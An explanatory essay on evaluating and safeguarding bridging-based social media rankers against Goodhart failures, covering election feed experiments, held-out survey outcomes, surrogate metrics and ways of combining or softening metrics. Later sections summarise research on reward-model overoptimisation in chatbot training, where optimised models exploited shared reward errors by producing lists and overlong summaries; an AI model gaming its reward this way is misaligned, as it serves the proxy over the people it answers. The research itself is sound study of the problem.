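William Brady and colleagues (2026), in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, built their own rankers on Bluesky, a platform similar to X that lets outsiders supply feeds. They enrolled 2,000 people for eight weeks around the 2024 election, and 1,475 completed the study. Each person received one of three feeds. The first showed posts in chronological order, and the second ranked them by predicted engagement. The third, the redesigned feed, also started from predicted engagement, but it demoted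 posts on civic topics that were toxic or came from extremely frequent posters, and promoted constructive ones.

The engagement feed contained much more moral, emotional and group-related content than Bluesky as a whole, while the chronological feed was close to the platform's average. The redesigned feed contained less of this content than the engagement feed and was less toxic. Northwestern University (2026) emphasises that the redesign did this without spoiling users' overall experience. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling* (2026) likewise presents the redesigned algorithm as offering hope for a less hostile experience.

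These results describe the posts in people's feeds, not the attitudes of the people who read them. When *Nature* sent the plan for the study to referees, one objected that measuring what the feeds contained "sounds almost like a manipulation check, not a primary outcome". A manipulation check confirms that a treatment changed what it was meant to, like a blood test showing that patients took their pills. Brady and colleagues replied that the result wasn't guaranteed. Their ranker demoted toxic posts, but a post can be moral and emotional without being toxic, such as an apology full of shame, so the ranker might have left most moral and emotional content in place. That reply is fair for a study of which kinds of content occur together, but the referee's objection is right for anyone who wants to know whether the ranker improved relations between the parties.

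The redesigned feed did not measurably improve users' attitudes. Compared with the engagement feed, it had no significant effect on how much toxic or political content people thought there was on Bluesky. It also had no significant effect on how extreme their opinions were on six political issues, with estimates all within about one point on a 100-point scale. Contrary to the designers' aims, users of the redesigned feed judged it more acceptable to post toxic political content, by 3.9 points before the election and 3.7 after it.

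People with the engagement feed saw more toxic posts than people with the chronological feed, but before the election they gave estimates of how much of Bluesky's content was toxic and political that were 3.75 points lower. The contents of the feeds alone would not have predicted this difference.

The researchers originally planned to make partisan animosity a main outcome, but moved it to the exploratory analyses after referees warned that the sample was too small to detect a realistic effect. A referee who later reviewed the finished study wrote that the chronological feed lowered users' own animosity and mentioned no such effect for the redesigned feed. If that result holds, users did better on this outcome with a chronological feed than with prosocial ranking. The result needs replication, because chronological feeds had no measurable effect on polarization in the much larger 2020 experiments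 on Facebook and Instagram.

Users of the redesigned feed also saw slightly fewer constructive posts than users of the engagement feed, even though the ranker promoted such posts. Brady and colleagues found two likely reasons. First, about 10% of the posts that the classifier labelled constructive also expressed moral outrage, often in an indignant last sentence after a reasoned argument, and engagement ranking promoted these along with other outrage. Second, the most frequent posters wrote more constructive posts and more toxic posts, on average, than other people, so the ranker removed both when it demoted these posters. A platform that looked only at the ranking formula would have assumed that users were seeing more constructive posts.

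### Initial validity, but not decay

In all three experiments, the researchers clearly changed the feeds. The effects on people were smaller and less consistent:

| Experiment | Change in the feed | Outcomes that moved | Outcomes that did not measurably move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial Ranking Challenge, five rankers pooled | Posts reordered, replaced or added | Affective polarization (down), general trust (reported as up), experience on the platforms (worse) | Empathy, support for violence, news knowledge, well-being |
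| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts down 91% or up 23% | Warmth towards the other party (up or down) | Emotions in the survey after the experiment |
| Brady and colleagues, redesigned feed compared with engagement feed | Less toxic and divisive content | Acceptance of toxic posting (up) | Perceived amount of toxic content, extremity of opinions |

These experiments test a metric's initial validity, but they cannot show whether it would decay under optimisation.

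Creators had no reason to adapt to so few readers. If a platform adopted such a ranker, creators might write more constructively, as the researchers hope, or they might learn which phrases the classifier scores as compassionate.

The researchers ran each ranker in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge at essentially one optimisation strength. The two Uprank rankers optimise different measures, but with the same strength. The Diverse Approval team raised the minimum share of civic posts from 15% to 20% for nine days in October, but they did so for everyone in the group at once and lowered it again before the next main survey. The two experiments on X come closer to varying the strength, since one reduced hostile posts and the other increased them. But a 91% cut and a 23% rise had effects of about the same size, and the inserted posts came from other participants' feeds, so the two results do not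 lie on a single dose-response curve.

The optimization pressure was also weak because the Uprank rankers could only reorder about 50 posts that the platform had already chosen. A user who scrolled through all of them saw the same posts as before in a different order. A pool that small rarely contains a post with a badly inflated score. A ranker built into a platform would have such posts in its pool far more often.

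Neither the null results nor the positive ones therefore settle whether there is a Goodhart failure. Add News reduced polarization when it inserted posts into the feeds of 1,444 people, but that does not show what the 95 news organisations would publish if what they published determined their place in everyone's feed.

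## How can outcomes kept out of the ranker show that a metric has drifted?

A platform that ranks by a bridging score can check the score against a held-out outcome, which is a measure never used to train or tune the ranker. For example, the platform can ask users how they feel about their political opponents. The field experiments of 2024 tested each ranker for weeks or months, at essentially one strength. A platform also needs to know whether the score is still associated with better relations two years later, when the score may have a larger weight and creators have learned what it rewards.

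### Setting up the check

The platform begins by writing down its outcomes, the exact questions it will ask, and how it will combine the answers. If it chose afterwards, it could report whichever outcome happened to improve. *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024), the public registration of the experiment with five rankers, listed ten main outcomes before any of the rankers started. But *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* discloses that the registration did not say precisely how to combine the polarization questions, and that the researchers later merged two outcomes about people's experiences on the platforms.

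Survey answers have to stay out of tuning as well as training. An engineer who tries several weights for the bridging score and keeps the one with the best survey results has tuned the ranker on the survey, even if no answers entered the training data. Putting a separate team in charge of the survey makes this less likely.

Next, the platform randomly assigns users to several groups. One group, the holdout, stays on the old ranker, and the others get the bridging score at different weights. All other updates should reach every group at the same time. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a write-up of a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, warns that companies often add one change after another to a long-running test, so the final difference between groups reflects all of them.

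All the groups answer the same questions before the change and every few months after it. The platform then plots the answers against the bridging score of each group's feed. Here are three invented sets of results, in standard deviations above the holdout:

| Weight on bridging | Bridging score of the feed | Warmth, if the metric holds up | Warmth, if optimisation goes too far | Warmth, if the metric was never valid |
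|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (holdout) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.036 | 0.030 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.048 | 0.010 | 0 |

When optimisation goes too far, the score keeps rising while warmth peaks and then falls, and the platform should go back to a weight of 2. If warmth never moves, a lower weight won't help and the platform needs a better metric. Warmth could also decline over time at a constant weight. That might mean creators have adapted or someone is manipulating the score. The survey wouldn't show which, so someone would have to examine the top-scoring posts and the accounts that approved them.

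The platform should also decide in advance what will trigger a rollback. A reasonable rule is to return to the last weight that worked if a higher weight raises the score but lowers warmth by more than chance would explain. The platform might also roll back if the confidence interval rules out any worthwhile gain. A non-significant result alone is not enough reason to roll back, since a small survey will produce one whatever the ranker does. Frequent checks also cause false alarms. Testing the accumulating data ten times at the 5% level will show a spurious effect about 19% of the time, so each check needs a stricter threshold.

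Facebook used part of this design in 2018. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it surveyed 100,000 people to compare users who had its new "meaningful social interactions" ranking with a group that had gone without the changes for six months, and found no difference in general well-being. Zuckerberg had justified the new ranking partly by its benefits for well-being, so the survey tested a stated goal. But a single comparison can't show whether the metric's relationship to well-being had weakened or had never been strong.

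### How many people it takes

For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

where d is the effect in standard deviations, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the effect. An effect of 0.03, about what the five prosocial rankers achieved on polarization, takes about 17,400 people per group. Detecting the drop from 0.030 to 0.010 in the table takes about 39,200 per group, or 157,000 for all four. If one user in fifty answers the survey, the platform has to invite nearly 8 million.

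Asking people the same questions beforehand reduces the sample size needed. If earlier and later answers correlate at r, adjusting for the earlier ones multiplies the required sample size by 1 − r². At a correlation of 0.8, a required sample of 17,400 falls to about 6,300. The reduction is smaller for questions that people answer less consistently.

An experiment can measure some outcomes much more precisely than others. Based on the standard errors in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, its pooled analysis had an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.034 in polarization. Empathy, which is closer to the bridging goal, would have had to change by 0.078 for the same chance of detection.

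By the same formula, Facebook's survey could detect a difference of about 0.018 if its 100,000 people were split evenly between two groups. Its null result is therefore fairly informative about average well-being over six months.

### Missing answers and slow effects

Many people stop answering surveys partway through a study. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, 16,823 people completed the first survey, 5,700 the second and 3,739 the last, although the researchers had planned for up to 12,000. About 53% of the final sample answered at least one later survey, and this share differed by only about two percentage points between the control group and any ranker group.

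Similar response rates don't rule out bias, because different kinds of people may have dropped out of each group. Suppose a new ranker annoys strong partisans, and 3% of the users assigned to it stop answering. If those people were one standard deviation more polarized than average, the group's average polarization falls by about 0.03 standard deviations although nobody's feelings have changed. Comparing each person's answers with their own earlier ones removes this error. It doesn't help if people stop answering because their feelings have got worse, so the platform should also try to reach users who have left.

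Effects can also take time to appear. Participants in the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues describe said that a ranking change can take around a month to reach half its long-term effect on daily use. If half of the remaining effect appears each month, a two-week test captures a little under 30% of the total and a six-month test about 98%. Nobody has established how long ranking changes take to affect trust between political opponents.

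An effect may disappear or even change direction over time. For a random group of users, Facebook removed some quality signals from the ranking, mainly signals against clickbait and pages full of advertisements. After a month these users were more active than other users and viewed about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted sensational videos, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered after three months.

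The workshop participants thought such reversals were rare and overrepresented in publications because they are interesting. Microsoft could not find one experiment in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction. But the participants listed changes to content quality as an exception, and a prosocial ranker makes that kind of change.

### Predicting slow outcomes from quick ones

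Platforms can't wait two years for every decision, so they use surrogates, short-term measures that predict a long-term outcome. The best-known method is the surrogate index, developed by Susan Athey and colleagues. A platform fits a model to past data on users' early behaviour and later outcomes, to predict, say, trust after a year from several reactions in the first two weeks. In a new two-week test, it applies the model to the treatment and control groups. The difference between their average predictions is the estimated long-term effect.

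*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three assumptions behind this method. First, the test must assign users at random, allowing for any known differences between them, as an A/B test does. Second, among users with the same background and the same early reactions, the ranker must have no further effect on the outcome. Third, the relation between early reactions and the outcome must be the same in the past data as in the test. The second assumption is less plausible when a change to the ranker is permanent, because the change keeps affecting people after the two weeks. Optimisation makes the third less plausible, because creators and engineers start to target the early reactions directly.

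Surrogates can still be useful for decisions. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) compared predictions from 14 days of Netflix data with results measured after 63 days. The predictions and results led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. The surrogate identified between 65% and 79% of the tests that Netflix would have launched based on the 63-day results. These surrogates were early measurements of the long-term outcome itself. Sigerson and colleagues say such measurements are often hard to beat. The equivalent for bridging would be an early survey about political opponents rather than a count of likes.

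### A proxy that points the wrong way

A surrogate may rise while the outcome it stands for falls. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains how this can happen when an unobserved trait influences both the surrogate and the outcome. For example, highly engaged users tend to stay with a service, but a change that increases engagement may still drive people away.

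In this invented example, half the users are trusting and half are wary. A new ranker replaces posts in which opponents explain their views with posts about pets. The table shows each user's weekly likes on posts from the other party and their warmth towards that party, from 0 to 100:

| | Likes, old ranker | Warmth, old ranker | Likes, new ranker | Warmth, new ranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting users | 10 | 60 | 13 | 58 |
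| Wary users | 2 | 30 | 5 | 28 |
| Average | 6 | 45 | 9 | 43 |

Under the old ranker, users with 8 more likes are 30 points warmer, or 3.75 points per like. A model fitted to these data predicts that 3 more likes will add about 11 points of warmth, but warmth falls by 2 points. Likes and warmth are just as strongly correlated across users under the new ranker as before, so a platform can detect the loss only by comparing with the holdout, not by rechecking the correlation.

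Researchers used the results of a 21-month advertising experiment at Pandora, a music service, to check several ways of estimating long-term effects from non-experimental data. Sigerson and colleagues report that the estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign, even with detailed controls.

### Learning from past experiments

A platform can avoid this trap by asking whether past changes that raised a proxy also raised the outcome, instead of whether users with high proxy scores also have good outcomes. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, did this with 307 A/B tests of a recommendation system. They define a proxy's quality as the correlation between its measured effect in a test and the true effect on the long-term outcome:

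quality = ρ / √(1 + noise / signal)

Here ρ is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and on the outcome. The noise is the variance caused by chance within a test, and the signal is the variance of the proxy's true effects across tests.

The best proxy therefore depends on the size of the test. For example, a survey question with a correlation of 0.8 but eight times as much noise as signal would have a quality of 0.27, while a count of likes with a correlation of 0.4 and about half as much noise as signal would have a quality of about 0.33. In a test with 16 times as many people, the noise would shrink by a factor of 16, raising the survey's quality to 0.65 and that of the likes to 0.39. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) applies similar reasoning to combining proxies with the real outcome, giving the outcome more influence in experiments large enough to measure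 it.

Even a carefully chosen proxy can be weak. Tripuraneni and colleagues' best combination of proxies had a quality of 0.30 on tests kept out of the fitting. Under their model, which assumes effects are normally distributed around zero, its measured effect would have the same sign as the true long-term effect about 60% of the time. That figure includes many tests with tiny effects, where a wrong sign matters little.

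Comparing effects on the proxy and the outcome across tests can also mislead. If chance puts more enthusiastic users into one group, both will look better there, even if the change did nothing. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024) describes how this can hide a harmful proxy. Users who click more may also buy more, while changes that make items more like clickbait increase clicks and reduce purchases. In small experiments, the chance differences between groups can be larger than the true effects and make clicks look helpful.

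For instance, suppose the true effects correlate at −0.5, the chance errors correlate at 0.7, and the errors have twice the variance of the true effects. The measured effects then correlate at +0.3. Bibaut and colleagues correct for this by estimating how the errors vary together and subtracting that from the measured relation. Across 96 comparisons at Netflix, the correction typically removed about 63% of the bias. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) reports that Netflix then checked a new proxy, built with these methods, against 123 past tests before adopting it.

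Netflix and Google have hundreds of tests from which to choose a surrogate, but a platform that wanted one for political trust would need many long experiments that had measured political trust. The platform would also have to assume that new changes resemble old ones, as Tripuraneni and colleagues acknowledge. A participant in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop described how that assumption fails. A company finds that changes which increase activity on day 7 also increase it on day 60, so it starts sending notifications every seven days. Activity on day 7 rises, but the increase no longer predicts higher activity on day 60. The team has optimised the surrogate as a ranker optimises a proxy metric, so even a surrogate chosen from good experiments needs checking against a long-running holdout.

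### Creators write for both groups

A holdout of users measures how the ranking affects viewers but can miss its effect on creators. If 95% of users have the new ranker, creators will write for it, and the other 5% will see many of the same posts. Suppose creators respond to a bridging score with blander posts, which lower warmth by 0.05 standard deviations in both groups. If the ranking itself adds 0.02 for the users who have it, the platform will report a gain of 0.02, even though their warmth is 0.03 lower than if the ranking had never launched.

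Cunningham and colleagues note that platforms' long-running tests of chronological feeds are limited because they measure effects only on viewers. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge has the same limitation, since it also assigned individual users to conditions.

The alternative is to assign whole regions or online communities. A local newspaper or a city councillor has most of their readers in one region, so they have a reason to adapt to the ranker used there. The drawback is that people in the same region resemble each other, so each additional respondent adds less information. The required sample grows by a factor of

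1 + (m − 1)c

where m is the number of respondents per region and c is the share of the variation in answers that lies between regions. With 1,000 respondents in each region and a c of only 0.01, the factor is about 11. Detecting an effect of 0.03 then takes about 192 regions per group. Surveying more people in each region hardly helps, because even an unlimited number would leave the requirement at about 174 regions. Surveys before the launch reduce it by removing lasting differences between regions.

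Assigning by region also works badly for national politicians and publishers, because their audiences are in both groups of regions. Countries are more self-contained, but there are too few of them. Communities such as Reddit's forums are numerous, though many people belong to several.

A platform could combine the two methods by keeping a random 5% of users on the old ranker in each region that gets the new one. It could then measure the effect of the ranking on viewers by comparing these users with others in the same region. To measure the effect of creators' changes, it could compare them with users in the untouched regions, who also have the old ranker but see different posts.

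### When the held-out outcome becomes a target

Each time a team uses a held-out outcome to choose a ranker, the outcome becomes a less independent check. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues analysed this problem in 2015 in work on adaptive data analysis, where people choose each analysis after seeing the results of earlier ones. Ordinary statistical tests assume that the analyst chose the question without looking at the data. A team that revises its ranker after every survey breaks that assumption, and may end up with a ranker that fits chance patterns in its sample.

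The effect can be large compared with what prosocial rankers achieve. Suppose a team tests 100 rankers that don't change the outcome, using two separate groups of 17,400 people for each ranker. The best ranker will appear, by chance, to improve the outcome by about 0.027 standard deviations, which is as large as the pooled effect on polarization in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. With 20 such rankers, the apparent improvement will be about 0.020 standard deviations.

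Dwork and colleagues' remedy is to limit what the analyst learns from the held-out data. The analyst works with one dataset, and a procedure compares each result with the held-out set. If the two roughly agree, the procedure only confirms the result. If they differ, it returns an answer with random noise added. A platform could similarly let product teams use one group of survey respondents and reserve another. The teams would learn only whether the reserved group contradicted their result.

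Surveying new respondents helps rule out chance results, but it does not correct a flawed question. If a platform launched the rankers that most narrowed the gap between people's feeling-thermometer ratings of their own party and the other party, it would still favour rankers that cool people's feelings towards their own party, even with a new sample each time. To detect this, the platform needs an outcome that the flaw does not affect, such as warmth towards the other party alone.

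### Outcomes that conflict

A single held-out outcome can also miss harm to other outcomes. In the Strengthening Democracy megastudy, published in *Science* in 2024, Voelkel and colleagues tested 25 treatments meant to reduce partisan animosity and antidemocratic attitudes. One treatment lowered animosity but raised support for partisan violence, so a platform that measured only animosity would have considered it a success.

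The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, which took its approach from that study, did measure support for violence. It estimated a non-significant rise of 0.020 standard deviations (95% interval −0.015 to 0.055), so it cannot rule out an increase twice as large as the fall in polarization.

Measuring more outcomes requires a larger sample to keep false alarms rare. With ten independent outcomes tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. Testing each at the 0.5% level instead raises the sample needed to detect an effect of 0.03 from 17,400 to about 29,600 people per group. A platform may reasonably want a looser threshold for serious harms, because rolling back a harmless ranker does much less harm than keeping one that makes violence more acceptable.

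### What platforms and outsiders can do now

Platforms already have most of the tools needed to run these tests. According to Sigerson and colleagues, those with more than 10 million monthly users run from 10,000 to more than 100,000 experiments a year, and at least seven platforms run some tests of a single feature for three months or longer. But the long-term outcomes they describe are mostly commercial, such as daily users and revenue. Companies also tend to reserve long holdouts for their most important changes, because maintaining an old version is expensive and keeps some users from a better one.

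Two platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that they used user satisfaction surveys to evaluate launches or long-term progress. Most ranking changes moved the answers too little to detect. A Facebook document described measures of sentiment as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions". Narrower questions work better. Meta has regularly asked users whether they had experienced problems such as bullying or misinformation in the past week. In 2020, Instagram found that, compared with a holdout, recent changes had reduced the reported severity of bullying but not how common it was. Such surveys could give early warning that a civility score has drifted.

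Outside researchers can build their own holdout with a browser extension. They could run the same ranker at several weights and collect survey answers that the platform can't access. The main obstacle is recruitment. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge spent more than $400,000 on recruitment, or about $43 for each person in the final sample, and for a few weeks it nearly exhausted the supply of participants from American market-research companies. At that price, two groups of 17,400 people each would cost about $1.5 million. The Challenge's researchers think that monthly reminders and clearer information about payment would have kept more people in the study.

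An extension can't make creators adapt, but regular public surveys can detect the effects if they do. The Neely Social Media Index, from which the Prosocial Ranking Challenge took its questions about experiences, surveys Americans about several platforms. If only one platform adopted a bridging score, researchers could add questions about political opponents and compare trends in the answers across platforms. This comparison would be weaker than a randomised one because people choose their platforms and many use more than one. But it would include the effects of changes in what creators write, and researchers could begin before the launch without asking the platform for access.

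## Do several metrics, or weaker optimisation, prevent the failure?

A held-out outcome can show that a platform's bridging score has drifted, but often only after months. A platform can also try to prevent the failure by ranking posts on several metrics, so that an error in one matters less, or by optimising less hard. Each approach works against only some errors, and each can lose some benefit if the original metric was good.

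### Four ways to combine metrics

A value model normally adds up its metrics, so a high score on one makes up for low scores on the others. Ranking by the minimum uses only each post's lowest score. A floor excludes posts that score too low on any metric, and the ranker then sorts the rest, for instance by the sum of their scores. In an invented example, three posts have scores from 0 to 100. One is a slogan that got most of its approval from fake accounts, and honest readers would have given it 20.

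| Post | Approval from both sides | Civility | Worth the reader's time | Sum | Minimum | Sum, with a floor of 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slogan with faked approval | 100 | 50 | 30 | **180** | 30 | excluded |
| Fair account of a housing dispute | 50 | 55 | 55 | 160 | **50** | 160 |
| Rude but informative complaint about schools | 45 | 40 | 90 | 175 | 40 | **175** |

Each rule ranks a different item first. The sum puts the slogan first because its faked approval makes up for its other scores. With genuine approval, the slogan would score 100 and come last. The minimum ranks it last with or without the faked approval.

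The floor stops the slogan from winning here, but five more points on the reader survey would let it qualify and win with a score of 185. Creators therefore have a reason to do just enough to clear every floor and put the rest of their effort into whichever metric is easiest to raise.

Ranking by the minimum score is harder to game, but it lets a low score on any one metric push a post down the ranking, even if that metric is faulty. Suppose the author of the housing post writes in African American English and a biased civility classifier takes off 30 points. The post's sum falls by about a fifth, but its minimum falls by half, from 50 to 25, which moves the post from first place to last when posts are ranked by minimum.

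A platform can also keep a set of acceptable trade-offs, called the Pareto frontier. It discards an option only if another is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. None of the three posts is discarded, because each is best on at least one metric. The slogan would stay on the frontier however badly it did on the other metrics, so this rule does not protect against one inflated score.

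The frontier is more useful for comparing whole rankers. Suppose ranker A raises warmth towards opponents by 0.02 standard deviations and cuts time spent by 1%, B raises warmth by 0.03 and cuts time by 4%, and C raises warmth by 0.01 and cuts time by 2%. The platform can discard C, which is worse than A on both measures, but has to decide whether B's extra warmth is worth the lost time. Ovadya and Thorburn call it an open question how far bridging and engagement conflict, and this kind of comparison would answer it for one platform.

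### Metrics that share their errors

Averaging several metrics cancels out errors only if the errors differ. If each of k metrics has an error variance of 1 and any two errors correlate at ρ, the error variance of the average is

ρ + (1 − ρ)/k

If each metric's error has a variance of 1 and the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging five metrics reduces the error variance to 0.6, and adding more metrics cannot reduce it below 0.5. With independent errors, averaging five would reduce it to 0.2. If the goal also has a variance of 1, averaging five metrics raises the correlation between score and goal from 0.71 to 0.79 when the errors are correlated, and to 0.91 when they are independent.

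Selection makes shared errors more important. If everything is normally distributed, five-sixths of the overestimate among the top-ranked posts comes from errors that all five metrics share. For example, a pet video may do well on approval, civility and user surveys.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested the idea on the reward models used to train chatbots. They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined the scores of this set, called an ensemble. As in the experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, a much larger model stood in for human judges. The researchers mislabelled a quarter of the training comparisons to imitate disagreement among people.

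The researchers compared ranking answers by the mean of the models' scores, the minimum, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement between models. With the mean, one inflated score can make an answer win. Suppose the five models score one answer 2, 2, 2, 2 and 12, and score another 3 each. The first wins on the mean (4 to 3) but loses on the minimum (2 to 3). When the researchers picked the best of up to 12,500 answers using the noisy data, using the mean eventually made answers worse, while using the other two rules did not. Ensembles improved final quality by up to about 75% over single models.

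Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?*, which used human preference data. They used a larger reward model to compare optimised summaries of Reddit posts with ordinary ones. Summaries optimised against a single reward model won 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared their initial training and 90% for one whose members did not. Taking the minimum of an ensemble's scores generally worked less well than other ways of combining them.

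Some failures remained because every model in the ensemble made the same mistake. About 8% of the answers in the chatbot's preference data were lists, but after training against the ensemble, roughly half of the chatbot's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length. The optimised answers were unlike anything in the training data, and the models all extrapolated in the same wrong direction. Because the models agree in such cases, checking for disagreement between them cannot detect this kind of extremal Goodhart.

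Later work has mostly reduced the computation that ensembles need. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), one model with three scoring heads performed about as well as three separate models. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes other methods that average the models' parameters and cites work stressing that the signals themselves should be diverse.

Using five civility classifiers trained on the same labels adds little over using one, since all of them may overrate polite contempt. A text score, a pattern of reactions and a survey probably share fewer errors. The ranker in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge that combined bridging and toxicity scores took both from Perspective, so its metrics were less diverse.

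### Goods missing from the objective

Even accurate metrics can do harm if together they leave out something that people value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a strong version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They assume that people value several goods and always prefer more of each, that the objective covers only some of them, and that limited resources eventually force trade-offs between goods. They also assume that the optimiser continues until it can't raise the objective any further. Under these assumptions, if the process converges, every good missing from the objective ends up at its lowest possible level.

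That alone does not necessarily leave people worse off. The further result is that their overall welfare falls below any given level if an omitted good can fall far enough and extreme trade-offs eventually become impossible or harmful. Diminishing returns to each good can be enough to meet the second condition.

One of their examples is a content feed with four goods: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. The objective includes only revenue and engagement quality. Here is one possible path, with starting values chosen for illustration and zero as the lowest level of each good:

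| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Objective | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimisation helps at first, because revenue and engagement quality start out scarce. Total value then falls below its starting point while the objective keeps rising.

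The assumption of scarce resources is realistic because a feed has a limited number of places. If a platform ranks by approval, civility and time spent, a post that explains an opponent's reasoning can lose its place to one that scores slightly higher on those three. Adding a fourth metric does not help if it doesn't measure understanding either.

Other assumptions of the theorem fit this kind of ranker less well. A ranker that chooses among 1,700 existing posts cannot optimise without limit, and some of those posts may both win approval and increase understanding. The theorem also doesn't establish how soon the losses start, so a broader set of metrics could delay them for a long time.

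Including the goal in the objective does not guarantee success either. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a case where the objective gives a high reward for the goal and a small one for a step towards it. Reaching the goal commits the agent to a long stretch with little reward, so an agent that maximises its average reward stays at the intermediate step. A ranker rewarded for civility as well as trust might similarly optimise for civility instead of trust, because civility is quicker to produce.

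### Asking users what they want

Surveys are an obvious addition to engagement signals. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* tested them with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. The researchers collected about 20 tweets per user, half from the engagement feed and half from the chronological one, and asked about each tweet whether the user wanted to see others like it. They then built each user a feed from the ten tweets with the most positive answers.

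The survey-based feed contained less anger and hostility than the engagement feed, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Users objected more to attacks on their own side than to attacks on their opponents. Hostility towards the user's opponents barely changed, appearing in 34% of political tweets in the engagement feed and 33% in the survey-based feed. The survey metric improved the average tone but reduced exposure to the other side, and users need some of that exposure to understand their opponents.

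The researchers then added a second metric. They scored each answer 1 for yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for no, and took half a point off tweets that expressed hostility towards either side. A hostile tweet that the user wanted still ranked above one to which the user was indifferent, so the penalty in effect only broke ties. This table compares all three feeds with the chronological one, in standard deviations:

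| | Engagement | Survey answers | Survey answers, hostility penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
| Partisan hostility in tweets | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Users' feelings about the other side | −0.17 | −0.10 | +0.05 |

With the tie-breaking penalty, only 17% of political tweets attacked the user's opponents, and users wanted the tweets just as much as before. The penalty also avoided the drop in exposure to the other side. This is the strongest evidence here for combining two metrics, but it worked because the survey allowed only three answers, which left many tweets tied.

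A platform would find this result harder to repeat, because the researchers had each user's real answers, whereas a platform has to predict most of them. The pool was also tiny, and the analysis was exploratory. Users reported their feelings tweet by tweet, which does not show whether a month of such a feed would make them like their opponents more.

### Optimising less hard

Weaker optimisation limits the damage from errors that nobody has identified. A platform can weaken optimisation by capping the weight on the prosocial metric. In the earlier example, the metric and the goal correlate at 0.6 and engagement is unrelated to both. If the platform shows the top 1% of posts and weights bridging and engagement equally, the average post shown is 1.13 standard deviations above the mean on the goal, compared with 1.60 if it ranks on bridging alone. The cap therefore loses 30% of the benefit if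 the metric is good.

Capping the weight on bridging does not keep out posts with wildly inflated scores. Even if bridging has a quarter of the weight of engagement, a post that scores 10 on bridging would reach the top 1% more than half the time. Capping the score works better. If every score above 2 counts as 2, the inflated post has no advantage over other posts that score at least 2. Facebook's posts with a billion points show why such a limit can matter. However, the ranker then no longer separates very good posts from excellent ones.

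Early stopping means halting optimisation at the point where the goal might start to suffer. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) simulated agents in small artificial worlds, such as grids and mazes of branching paths, and trained them on rewards that differed from the true one to varying degrees. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward first rose and then fell as optimisation increased. They derived a stopping rule that provably avoids this fall. In the other experiments, stopping early could not have raised the true reward and might have lowered it. The proportion of experiments with a fall depends on the worlds they chose, so it is weak evidence of how often the failure would occur in feeds.

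A platform would need a held-out outcome to know when to stop increasing the metric's weight. In the earlier invented trial, stopping at a weight of 2 preserves the gain in warmth if the metric deteriorates at higher weights. But if the metric doesn't deteriorate, stopping there gives up a quarter of the warmth that a weight of 4 would have added.

A quantiliser, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, chooses at random from the top share q of the options instead of taking the highest-scoring one. Its expected harm is at most 1/q times that of a random choice from all the options. If one post in a thousand has a badly inflated score, a random choice from the top tenth picks such a post at most 1% of the time.

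The benefit lost by selecting less strictly depends on how selective the ranker would otherwise be. In the earlier example, choosing from the top tenth instead of the top thousandth loses about half the benefit if all errors are normally distributed, but avoids losing all of it if inflated posts would otherwise take every place. Inflated posts do little harm in the top hundredth, so choosing from the top tenth instead gives up more than a quarter of the benefit to prevent a small loss.

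Choosing at random among good-enough posts uses a fixed score threshold, whereas a quantiliser chooses from a top share of the pool. The two methods can be identical if the pool doesn't change, but they differ when creators respond. With a fixed threshold, a creator whose post already passes gains nothing by raising its score, which weakens the incentive to produce bridging-bait. But creators can flood the pool with posts that barely pass, and random selection will then show many of them. The quantiliser's guarantee doesn't prevent this either, because it limits harm relative to whatever is in the pool.

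Combining weaker optimisation with several metrics may work better than either alone. When Coste and colleagues used reinforcement learning, taking the lowest score from several reward models, or penalising disagreement among them, reduced overoptimisation but did not end it. Adding a small penalty for moving away from the original chatbot ended it without noticeably lowering quality. With a single reward model, that added penalty had to be 20 times as large and made the answers clearly worse.

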